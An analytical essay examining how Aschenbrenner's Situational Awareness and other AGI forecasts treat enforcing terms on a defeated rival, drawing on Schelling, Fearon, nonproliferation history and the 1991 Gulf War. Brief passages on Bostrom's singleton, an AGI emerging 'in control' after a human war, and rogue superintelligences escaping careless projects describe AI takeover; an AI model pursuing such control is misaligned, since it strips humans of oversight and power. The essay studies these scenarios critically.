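# How AGI scenarios and national-security essays of 2023–2025 handle rule after victory

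## What a victor has to do after winning

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Between 2023 and 2025, several widely read essays and scenarios predicted that the country leading in such systems could defeat any rival's armed forces. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote one of them, compared that lead to the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991. The prediction covers a war, or the threat of one, but the winner would also have to decide what to do with a country whose people still live there, run its power stations and remember how they built what they had before the war.

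Rule after victory is everything a victor must do to get and keep what it wants from a defeated or outmatched society. This is a different task from defeating an army. A missile destroys a tank whether or not the crew cooperates, but a tax office, a port or a ban on some line of research has so far always needed people to do the work, or at least to stop what they were doing before.

### What "decisive" already includes

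The winning lead is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage". Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the exact term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 5, Bostrom defines it as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He links it to a "singleton", his term for a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top.

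Bostrom's definition therefore includes domination. Military overmatch is less than that, since it is only the ability to destroy a rival's armed forces while losing little of one's own. Showing that AI would let one navy find and sink all of another navy's submarines would establish overmatch, but not yet the advantage Bostrom defined. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, because the holder may also have to be safe from every later attack.

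Even overmatch is open to doubt. An analysis in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, cites nuclear weapons that are not connected to any network, physical limits on how far a submarine's engine noise carries usable information, and the likelihood that governments would harden their arsenals if they saw the danger coming. It also acknowledges that an AI might attack the systems that carry launch orders. If overmatch were total, the political half of Bostrom's definition would still need a separate argument.

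Discussions of the Spanish conquest of the Americas show how easily winning and ruling afterward are conflated. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report in which sole possession of superintelligence might make a nation "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant offered the conquest as a model case because a few hundred men had twice taken an empire. Others replied that the Spaniards had held the opposing leaders hostage, that disease had done much of the killing, and that many local rebels had joined them. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, answered that an AGI would have local help too, and might emerge in control after a war between human factions. His reply is fair,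 but it implies that an AGI would need local help, and leaves open who would help and why.

The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a difficult case. A participant in Grace's group thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already lost much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Nobody can settle which of them was right. But even if the bombing had worked, it would have left only ruined cities, and the United States would still have needed a government in Moscow that took its orders.

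Bostrom has an explanation for American restraint. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine account of his argument, he thinks that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting such an advantage, including their dislike of staking everything on a coin toss, would not stop an artificial system. He therefore distinguishes having the advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale includes both in his definition, under which an actor holds the advantage if it has the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. Halting that development is a more modest goal than governing the planet, and much easier to test, but it still places a demand on a great many people, with no end date.

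### Taking something and being given it

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An armed state uses brute force to take or destroy something directly, and only the other side's strength matters. It uses coercion when it threatens harm so that the other side will choose to do what it wants, which makes the other side's wishes and fears matter a great deal.

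Schelling illustrates the difference between brute force and coercion with unarmed combat. A fighter can knock a man out by brute force. To make him walk to jail, the fighter has to coerce him, using a hold that hurts only when he resists. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," Schelling wrote, but he included seizing, disarming, expelling, confining and exterminating. A victor with narrow enough aims might therefore get by on brute force alone.

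For any other aim, Schelling thought that military victory only put the winner in a position to threaten violence, and that the winner got what it wanted if the threat worked. He noted that when nobody doubts who would win, the stronger side may skip the battle and go straight to bargaining. Many predictions about AI imagine a lead so plain that the rival never fights, but the stronger side would still have to bargain. Threats can play a part even when the aftermath is quiet. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, which Schelling explained by saying that the Danes submitted to violence the Germans held in reserve.

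To coerce someone, a victor has to make him understand what is wanted and believe both that refusal will hurt and that compliance will spare him. A victim who is certain to die either way has no reason to comply. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, describes soldiers as uneasy with coercion, because they associate the word with blackmail and few of them regard killing and dying as a kind of communication. Schelling complained that traditional military science had little to offer on how to use the power to hurt once the enemy army was gone.

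### Making people act, and keep acting

In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling coined "compellence" for the use of threats to make another party do something, as opposed to deterring it from acting. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, like a minefield that lies in place for years while the other side decides whether to walk into it. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the target can put off complying forever. It must also specify how much the target has to do, since someone ordered to go back needs to know how far, while someone ordered to stay put needs no further detail.

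A threat also needs an assurance that compliance won't bring further demands. A man who retreats a mile under threat needs some reason to believe that his enemy won't demand a second. Where compliance takes time, as it does when the target must give up an activity and never resume it, Schelling thought the victor needed a pledge, a hostage or a threat it could repeat. British airmen who bombed the villages of Arabian tribes between the world wars, after warning people to leave, asked for a fine and human hostages as well as an end to the tribes' raids. The hostages were apparently meant in part to let the British enforce the terms later without bombing again.

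A victor that wants lasting obedience can occupy the defeated country, controlling its territory directly with its own forces. It can also rule indirectly, leaving local rulers or officials in place and governing through them. Most real arrangements probably mix the two, since occupying troops rarely have the local knowledge to run basic services. Indirect rule takes fewer soldiers, but it makes the victor depend on officials who have their own aims and know the country better than the victor does.

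### The promise a stronger party cannot make

Terms should also bind the victor. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when war brings losses to both sides that a bargain could avoid. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when its maker will later be strong enough to break it.

His model is small. States A and B divide a stake worth 1 in every period, for ever. Each period A demands a share, and B gives way or fights. A would win a war now with probability p₁, and from the next period on with a higher probability p₂. Both discount the future by a factor δ, and war costs B an amount c. Once A is stronger it will ask for the most that B would rather concede than fight over, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ), and nothing A promises today changes that. The best A can do for B is to hand over the whole of the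 current period's stake. B still prefers to fight at once whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose, for illustration, that A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and fighting reduces B's payoff by half of one period's stake. If B gives way, it gets the whole stake now and a twentieth of it in each later period, for a discounted total of 1.45. If it fights now, its expected payoff is 4.5. B fights, even though neither side has misjudged the other, because it fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept".

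Fearon was writing about how wars start, and the LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to the period before one state reaches superintelligence. His argument should also apply to a settlement after defeat wherever the terms weaken the loser further. In Fearon's similar example of a dangerous concession, the Finns refused in 1939 to give Stalin a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because they feared he would use the gain to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war.

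This argument has limits. Fearon notes that a concession leads to war only under restrictive conditions. The parties can avoid fighting if they can hand over territory in slices small enough that the odds shift gradually. The stronger side can also give away or restrict some sources of its strength, though this is hard to reconcile with a plan whose whole purpose is to stay ahead. A loser with no means of fighting cannot go to war out of distrust, but it can hide things, stall and keep copies.

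### Five questions, and one order to close the laboratories

A text that goes beyond the victory has to deal with five matters, whatever it calls them:

- Terms: what does the victor demand of the loser?
- Agents: who carries it out on the ground?
- Verification: how does the victor see whether the loser complies?
- Enforcement: what follows refusal or partial compliance?
- Duration: how long does the arrangement last, and why does the victor keep it up?

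A victor that orders a defeated state to close its AI laboratories has to specify what the order covers. It must decide whether to include university departments, a bank that trains a fraud detector, the chips, and the several thousand people who know how to use them. Schelling observed that "at all" is a clear enough limit for spy flights but a vague one for subversion, which is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. AI research looks closer to subversion. The victor could use brute force and bomb every large data centre it can find without the defeated state's cooperation, but it would not learn where the surviving chips went or who has the trained models on a disk.

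Someone then has to go to the loser's laboratories and close them. If the victor sends soldiers, it is occupying at least part of the country and needs people who can recognise a training run. If it leaves the job to the loser's own ministry of industry, the officials closing the laboratories may be the ones who paid for them. A third possibility is that machines do the work, but the evidence for that has to be assessed separately.

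Verification, or checking that another party is keeping to terms, is easy at sites the victor knows about and hard at sites it doesn't. Inspectors can watch power use and trace chip sales, but a government that has moved a laboratory underground can report full compliance just as an honest one would. Coercion depends on telling the two apart. If the victor can't, and punishes honest officials along with cheats, the honest ones have no reason to stay honest.

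A loser might close nine of its twelve laboratories and ask for six more months. An army that can flatten the capital may have a credible response to outright defiance, but it has a poor one to partial compliance. Schelling describes a man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves. Nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Cutting off electricity or imports district by district is more proportionate to the offence. The victor can also stop the cutoffs when the loser complies, and the loser would otherwise gain nothing by complying.

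A laboratory that closed in March can reopen in October, so the victor has to enforce the order for years, even as its own government changes and people lose interest because the danger seems past. The victor's lead may keep growing and policing may get easier every year, but that would make Fearon's problem worse, because each year the loser would have less with which to resist the next demand. The victor might also get so far ahead that it stops caring what the loser's laboratories do. In that case the order is temporary, and the author should say when it ends.

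A superintelligence might work out the policing too, but the claim that it would needs support, and a calculation of how many missiles it could shoot down doesn't provide any.

### The texts and what their authors owe the reader

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a long essay, part forecast and part argument for a national AI programme. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is an essay about how well things could go with AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a policy paper, as are the 2025 papers from RAND, an American policy research institute. *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, is a scenario, a story with dated events and two endings. There are also some research papers and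 agendas on how a race to superintelligence might end.

It would be unfair to hold all these texts to one standard of detail. A forecast that narrates a defeat and then a settled world should at least outline the events in between. A policy recommendation should include more detail, because readers have to compare its burdens with those of the alternatives, and twenty years of inspections are a greater burden than a single strike. A research agenda can list verification as unsolved and still do its job. A text that stops at the victory also leaves a question open, which is different from getting it wrong. A text that says the loser will comply because it has no army left has answered the question, and should explain what threat and what assurance would make the loser comply.

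## "Situational Awareness" (2024): overwhelming force, then a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at the AI company OpenAI until the spring of 2024 and published *Situational Awareness* that June. One chapter, "The Free World Must Prevail", moves from automated research to complete military dominance over China, and then to a one-paragraph offer of peace. He expands on the offer in the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, which predicts that the American government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He described it a third time in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, and the three versions don't quite agree.

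### How a lead in research becomes a lead in war

Aschenbrenner expects AI research to be one of the first jobs that AI automates. He told Patel that 100 million automated researchers might do a decade of machine-learning work in a year, and that systems vastly smarter than humans could follow within a year or two. A billion of these systems would then work in other fields, including robotics, and robot factories would multiply. He writes that the leader's economy would dwarf the economies behind it within a decade at most.

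The same workforce, applied to weapons, would fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. A lead of one to three years would then be equivalent to a lead of two or three decades in the past, which "Situational Awareness" illustrates with the Gulf War.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle, since a country that can still destroy an enemy's cities can refuse almost any demand. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile on the other side. The result would be complete military superiority, achieved "without taking significant casualties". He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, though he told Patel he was more confident about the advantage after two years with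 robots. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), accepted the technological premises for the sake of argument and thought that a lead of a few years would then be "massive overkill".

Aschenbrenner wants to win first and negotiate second because of the risk of breakout, in which one party to a treaty races to build what the treaty forbids. He argues that the nuclear powers could cut their warheads from about 60,000 to about 10,000 because each side could still destroy the other, so a country that cheated by building 10,000 more would gain nothing. Had they all cut to zero, a country that built even one would have gained a great deal. He thinks AI is closer to the second case, because a party with a three-month lead might win outright. Zvi objects that this leaves "essentially zero hope in cooperation", and suspects that American unwillingness is a more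 likely obstacle than Chinese unwillingness. But Aschenbrenner gives up only on cooperation between near equals.

### The offer

*Situational Awareness* proposes that the US offer China and other adversaries a deal "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The US would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for nonproliferation, safety norms and some stability. The chapter *IV. The Project* has a stricter version for a broad group of countries, including non-democracies. The US would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. They would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on technology with both civilian and military uses. In the interview, Aschenbrenner said that China could do what it wanted, would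 get its "slice of the galaxy", and could keep computing power up to some agreed ratio.

A quota of computing power differs from a ban on superintelligence projects because it leaves China with advanced AI of its own. Earlier in the same conversation, Aschenbrenner had worried about Middle Eastern dictatorships seizing a quarter of the world's AI computing power. He told Patel that three to one was "not that great of a ratio", since the weaker side could still run 33 million extremely smart scientists, perhaps enough to develop new bioweapons. By that reasoning, China's quota would have to be far below a third of America's, which would come close to a ban.

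Aschenbrenner's plan goes straight to the bargaining that Schelling described, before any war. He plans for a rival that gives in to the US, not one it has conquered, so the Chinese government would still run China and the US wouldn't have to replace it. He writes that the adversaries will know that "their only option is to come to the table", but he doesn't describe what the US would do if they refused. On his account, the US could disarm China, but he gives no plan for what it would do with a country of 1.4 billion people afterwards.

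For a while, China could also attack. Patel asked why it wouldn't invade Taiwan or blow up a data centre in Arizona, given that an American victory was the worst case for China and already on its way. Aschenbrenner answered that the US would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, which he had earlier called "a terrible option", and that China might blow one up anyway. China would then be like the weakening state in Fearon's model.

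The offer therefore has to come late enough that China believes it has lost, but before the American lead is invulnerable and China has nothing left to bargain with. In that window, China could trade its ability to wreck the clusters for something firmer than a promise. The US would have a reason to agree because, as Aschenbrenner says, it would be "very scared" too. He doesn't say what China might get instead of a promise.

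### Permanent rule, for the side he fears

Aschenbrenner gives much more detail about a dictator's victory. In *Situational Awareness*, a dictator with superintelligence polices the population with millions of robots. Loyal AIs use mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection to assess every citizen for dissent. The army and police obey one person, so nobody can stage a coup or a rebellion. Past dictatorships were never permanent, he writes, but this one could be. He told Patel that under such a system no Gorbachev with doubts would ever have risen to power.

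This short passage covers most of what a ruler needs. Robots carry out orders and punish refusal, surveillance and lie detection verify compliance, and the arrangement lasts because it removes everything that used to end dictatorships. The claim that these machines would work still needs evidence, but it is specific enough to test. "Situational Awareness" gives no comparable account of how the offer to China would be carried out and enforced.

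Most of the passage, however, is about a dictator's own people. Aschenbrenner says of foreign countries only that a dictator could impose his will on them. Machines that can police China could presumably police other countries too, and the United States could presumably use its own to police China. He seems aware of this, because he writes that "anyone" will find it difficult to resist the temptation to lock in a grand plan for humanity, and he hopes that the wisdom of the American Framers will prevail. The noninterference he promises China therefore depends on the self-restraint of whoever controls the machines.

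Aschenbrenner moves easily between destroying a society and ruling it, as one exchange in the interview shows. Patel argued that a government without superintelligence would struggle to subdue armed citizens, and that this was why Vietnam and Afghanistan had been so hard. "They could just nuke the whole country," Aschenbrenner replied. His larger point was that laws, courts and constitutions, not rifles, restrain the American government. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain Afghanistan, where the US wanted a friendly government in Kabul and nuclear weapons could not have produced one.

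### Safety norms in somebody else's country

The offer states its terms more clearly than how they would be carried out or enforced. Chinese officials would presumably carry them out, since it would be interference for Americans to do so on Chinese soil. On checking and enforcement, Aschenbrenner told Patel that the quota would be "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever". In *IV. The Project* he writes that American leadership would develop the nonproliferation regime and "if necessary, enforce" it. He sets no end date for the limits and no condition under which they would lapse.

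These safety norms would reach far into a country's domestic affairs, because a ban on superintelligence projects covers chip plants, power stations, universities and army laboratories. *IV. The Project* also has the US subvert attempts by Russia, North Korea and Iran to build weapons with their own superintelligence, and develop tools to shut down rogue superintelligences that escape from "others' uncareful projects". Using those tools to shut down computers in Shenzhen would be hard to reconcile with noninterference.

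The best reply is that noninterference can mean only that the US would leave the Communist Party in power, stay out of its courts and its treatment of dissidents, and insist on nothing beyond the limits that Beijing had signed. Governments that let in nuclear inspectors don't usually think they have given up their independence. This could work if the forbidden activity is large and easy to find, and Patel suggested that it would be. Satellites can see data centres and their power use, the sites can't move, and a cruise missile can destroy one.

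It might not stay large, though. Aschenbrenner puts the gain from better algorithms at half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes about a third as much computing power each year as it did the year before. If that trend continued and China kept up with the algorithms, a system that needed a 100-gigawatt cluster when the two sides signed would need one gigawatt after four years and ten megawatts after eight. A 100-gigawatt cluster is visible from orbit, but a ten-megawatt one could pass for a factory. He also told Patel that it is hard to distinguish computers training an AI from computers only running one. An inspector can enforce a quota by counting chips, but to enforce a ban on certain projects he has to know what the chips are doing. The US would have to search smaller and more ordinary places every year, which would shrink even the narrow kind of noninterference.

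### A guarantee from the side that can disarm you

The US promises not to attack a country that it could disarm at will and that becomes less able to resist each year it complies. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, made harder because each new president would have to keep the promise. Patel briefly questioned whether China would get a "credible promise". Aschenbrenner answered, "You'll have AIs to help you enforce stuff," and Patel did not pursue the point.

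Aschenbrenner expects developers to program AIs to follow the constitution, much as generals must refuse unlawful orders. If American military AIs also refused to attack a country that was keeping to the treaty, and Chinese experts could verify this, the promise would bind the US more firmly than a signature could. But those experts would have to examine the most secret systems in the US, and much of *Situational Awareness* argues for securing those systems against China. If China had to take America's word about them, it would still be trusting the US to keep its promise. China could instead keep AIs strong enough to punish a violation, but then the US would have given up part of the lead that was supposed to make China negotiate.

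Allies might make the promise to China a little more secure. Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to build superintelligence under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists greater constraints on any individual country as an advantage over a US-only project. For China, that would mean several governments had to agree before anyone broke the promise, though all of them would be on the opposing side.

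A stronger reply is that an outmatched state may prefer an unreliable promise to none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values the deal at 6 if the US keeps its word, at 1 if the US breaks it after China has complied, and values refusing at 2. China should accept if it thinks the US is more than 20% likely to keep its word. If China thinks it could still catch up, and so values refusing at 4, that likelihood must exceed 60%. The reply is therefore strongest when the US lead is overwhelming and both sides know it, which is the case Aschenbrenner has in mind.

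Even then, the argument only explains why China would sign the deal, not why it would comply. A Chinese government that suspected betrayal would still hide what it could, so the less it trusted the guarantee, the more closely the US would have to monitor compliance.

### The nuclear precedent

Aschenbrenner points to the nuclear nonproliferation regime as "the only path that's been shown to work". Countries got help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not building bombs, and American military power backed the bargain. He models the AI offer on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

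India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and both have the bomb. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. India's case is awkward for the benefit-sharing half of the bargain, because the plutonium in its 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used American heavy water. The US had far more military power than North Korea but, with Seoul in range of North Korean artillery, didn't stop the programme, which is awkward for the half of the bargain about military power.

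A defender can answer that this is a good record. In 1963 President Kennedy saw a possibility that fifteen to twenty-five countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Aschenbrenner could add that the US held back from attacking North Korea because a war would have been too destructive, and that superintelligence would let the US enforce the rules with little harm to itself. Both points are reasonable, but the second makes the guarantee to China harder to believe, because the US could break its promise with little harm to itself as well.

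The world has also been able to live with the failures of nuclear non-proliferation, for a reason Aschenbrenner gives himself. If a rogue state goes from no bombs to one, he told Patel, "who cares?", because the established powers still have many more. *Situational Awareness* argues that AI is different because a state that broke a treaty and started a secret crash programme could gain a huge edge. He can reply that this applies to a close race, and that a cheat that starts two years behind won't catch a leader that keeps advancing. That reply addresses the balance of power, but not the bioweapons he fears from 33 million artificial scientists, since a single state like North Korea would be enough to cause that harm.

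The precedent also fits China poorly. The NPT recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and lets it keep its bombs, so China has never had to do what the AI offer would require. A closer parallel is the Baruch Plan of 1946, when only the US had atomic weapons. Washington proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, and to give up its own bombs once inspection and control were working. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner could say that the US of 1946 had nothing like the lead he predicts, and that Stalin had good reason to think he could catch up. Both points are true, but they make his argument depend on the size of the lead, and the precedent adds little support.

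Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, adds a physical objection. States could control the uranium-235 or plutonium-239 that a bomb needs, but anyone who steals a trained model can copy it without limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also reproduced advanced reasoning ability largely from published work and reverse engineering. The nearest AI equivalent to enriched uranium is advanced chips, which Belfield (2025) proposes to control in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would monitor national rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. The proposal therefore specifies how to check compliance and penalize violations, both of which Aschenbrenner leaves vague. The import ban would work best against countries that can't make their own chips, though, and Aschenbrenner argues at length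 that China can already make chips good enough for the race.

### How the political forecasts have fared

The offer depends on political events that Aschenbrenner forecast with dates, and reviewers have begun to check those forecasts. Dubach, using evidence up to 21 May 2026, finds that most of the forecasts about computing and energy had held up but most of the political ones had not. The leading American labs had not merged into a national project, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Controls on chip exports had loosened, though Aschenbrenner expected them to tighten. The Trump administration scrapped one set of rules in May 2025, and in January 2026 it began judging licence applications for certain advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Gulf states bought American chips, whereas Aschenbrenner had imagined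 offering benefits in exchange for restraint. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade, so Dubach calls the verdict provisional.

Aschenbrenner considers a two-year lead healthy and thinks a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post whose author discloses that AI probably wrote more than 30% of the text, estimates that open Chinese models were three to six months behind the best proprietary ones in June 2026. It says Aschenbrenner was wrong to forecast that open models would fade, and infers that locking down the labs "buys time, not denial". A reader objected that the open models were much further behind, and that investors plainly believe the leaders have a durable advantage. Public releases are also a poor guide to what a government could do in secret. But if the estimate is roughly right, the US lead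 in mid-2026 was too small for it to make Aschenbrenner's offer.

There is also some doubt about whether China is racing. Readers argued about this in the comments on *How did Leo do?*, a March 2026 evaluation on the EA Forum. One saw no evidence of an arms race. Another thought that Chinese companies looked much more competitive than in 2024, but that their government was discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips and treating chips as an ordinary industry in which to build up a national champion. If the second reader is right, Beijing might not think it had lost anything when the American offer arrived.

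## The Gulf War comparison and what happened in Iraq after 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early in 1991. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses that war to illustrate what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and that the coalition barely matched it in numbers, yet destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his count, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He uses the war only to illustrate military power, but the coalition's members went on making demands on Iraq for twelve years, so Iraq also offers evidence about what comes after a victory.

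### How well the figures hold up

The figure of 100 hours for the ground war is right. According to Air Force Magazine (1996), the ground assault began on 24 February, and President George H. W. Bush declared Kuwait liberated on the 27th and ordered a ceasefire for the 28th. The usual total for coalition deaths is 292, but the enemy killed only about half of them, and the rest died from accidents and other causes outside combat. The figure of 31 coalition tanks includes disabled tanks as well as destroyed ones, while a table on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon website, lists four. *desert storm stats* reproduces a US Central Command estimate, made a week after the ceasefire, that Iraq had lost 3,700 of its 4,280 tanks. By that estimate, Iraq lost more than 100 times as many tanks as the coalition, whichever coalition figure is used.

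The number of Iraqi deaths is much less certain. Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, estimates that 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi military personnel and about 3,500 civilians died. Ground fighting caused only about two-fifths of the military deaths, and bombing caused nearly all the others. The political scientist John Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, thinks probably no more than a few thousand soldiers died in the whole war. Aschenbrenner's lower figure is defensible, but his upper one looks too high.

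His weakest claim is about the size of the Iraqi army. Mueller ranks it sixth in the world at best, and says its strength on paper included hundreds of thousands of reserves and recruits, many of whom never turned up. American commanders thought they faced 545,000 men around Kuwait. The US Air Force's own survey later put the number at no more than 336,000, partly because many soldiers had not returned from leave. Others deserted under the bombing, and American officials put the desertion rate at 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Semifinal Verdict* reports that a congressional committee concluded that perhaps 183,000 were left when the ground war began. The 100 hours of ground fighting came at the end of a six-week war, and the coalition, with up to 795,000 troops, may have outnumbered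 the remaining Iraqis by four to one.

### Technology and mistakes

The defence analyst Stephen Biddle wrote *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) to explain why so few coalition soldiers died in the Gulf War. Fewer than one in 3,000 were killed, less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the 1967 war. Even the best published forecast had overestimated the losses threefold.

Biddle found that the seemingly obvious explanation, technology, didn't fit the record. The US Marines attacked mainly in tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army, which had newer ones. In hundreds of earlier mock battles at an Army training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the best tanks had almost always lost to a skilled opponent simulating the Soviet-designed T-72, which Iraq also used. Nor had the Iraqis all given up. Conscripts at the border surrendered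 in large numbers, but the elite Republican Guard fought back, and at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted the final attack.

Biddle's main case is the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February. One American troop of nine tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which gave away the tanks' positions and barely slowed a shell. Their forward posts sent no warning. During weeks of bombing, the crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so some mistook the first American shells for another air raid and left their tanks to take cover.

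Researchers had rebuilt this battle in a computer simulation, which let Biddle change one thing at a time.

| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but still get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but still sit behind loose sand | about 2 |
| Iraqis correct both mistakes | almost 50 |
| Americans lack thermal sights; Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
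| Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air; Iraqis make both mistakes | 40 |
| Americans arrive strung out; Iraqis make both mistakes | more than 25 |

Almost 50 vehicles was over 70% of the American force. Biddle concluded that technology and skill multiply each other's effects. Advanced weapons are devastating against an army that makes mistakes, but they give a much smaller advantage over one that makes none. However, this result comes from a simulation of one battle, and it assumes a very high level of Iraqi skill. Biddle (1997) explains in his reply to critics, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, that correcting both mistakes in the simulation gives the Iraqis American-quality skill in every respect.

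Biddle's critics disagreed with him and with each other. Daryl Press thought that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough alone. Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave it to the coalition's better information about the battlefield. As an example of technology winning alone, Press cited a battle at Wadi al Batin, where he thought Iraqi shells couldn't get through the armour of the Abrams, the newest American tank. The US Army had reported that the enemy destroyed no Abrams in the war, according to *Operation Desert Storm Early Performance Assessment of Bradley and Abrams*. Biddle answered that the Iraqis knocked out four Abrams at Wadi al Batin alone. He also argued that the Iraqis there were not skilled, because at least 76 T-72s had scored at most eleven hits at point-blank range. In *The Myth of Air Power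 in the Persian Gulf War*, Press (2001) still credited the ground troops' training and equipment, and argued that air power had been neither necessary nor sufficient.

Biddle also complained that Press explained why the coalition won easily, when the puzzle was why it won with so few casualties. The difference matters for the AI argument because Aschenbrenner predicts the defeat of a nuclear power "without taking significant casualties". He could reply that a superintelligence would bring skill as well as technology and would find every mistake a defender made. Biddle's simulations help his case, since the better the attacker's weapons became, the closer to perfect the defence had to be. But the 1991 war can't show that better equipment alone would win with so few casualties. China's army hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and nobody knows how many of Iraq's mistakes it would make.

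### Terms that needed Iraq's cooperation

The coalition liberated Kuwait, which was its war aim, by what Schelling called brute force. Iraqi soldiers had to leave, surrender or die, and the coalition did not need the Iraqi government to agree to anything.

The demands made of Iraq after the war depended on its cooperation. Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council passed on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and to let inspectors destroy or remove them. Iraq also had to renounce nuclear weapons, respect its border with Kuwait and accept liability for war damage. The International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect nuclear sites, and a UN commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the others. The trade embargo of August 1990 stayed in place, and the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that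 Iraq had disarmed.

On paper, the settlement imposed on Iraq was far more complete than the one Aschenbrenner offers China. It set a missile range limit in kilometres, named the inspectors, attached a penalty and set a condition for lifting it. Its weakness was the assurance that sanctions would end if Iraq disarmed. In May 1991 Bush said he didn't want to lift them while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the idea that disarmament alone should end them, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Saddam therefore had good reason to expect that sanctions could continue even if he disarmed.

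Simpler demands were more successful. In October 1994 Saddam moved Republican Guard units towards Kuwait, the US rushed in troops, and he pulled back. Satellite images could show whether the tanks had withdrawn. The following month Iraq formally recognised Kuwait and its border.

### The uprisings of March 1991

During the war, Bush had urged Iraq's soldiers and people to force Saddam aside. In early March, Shia rebels and mutinous soldiers rose in the south, and Kurds soon followed in the north. Within weeks the rebels held most of the country's 18 provinces. Coalition troops were still in southern Iraq but stayed out of the fighting. At the ceasefire talks their commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had let Iraq keep flying helicopters, and Saddam used them against the rebels. His forces crushed both uprisings in about a month. By most estimates they killed tens of thousands of people,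 and more than a million Kurds fled towards Turkey and Iran.

Poor planning was part of the reason. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) calls the war's ending haphazard, and Mueller criticises the planners for leaving the endgame until last. But the episode also shows that a battlefield defeat may do little to weaken a ruler's hold on his own country. Saddam's army had lost most of its tanks around Kuwait, but it could still retake Basra because it had loyal units, helicopters and commanders willing to fire on civilians.

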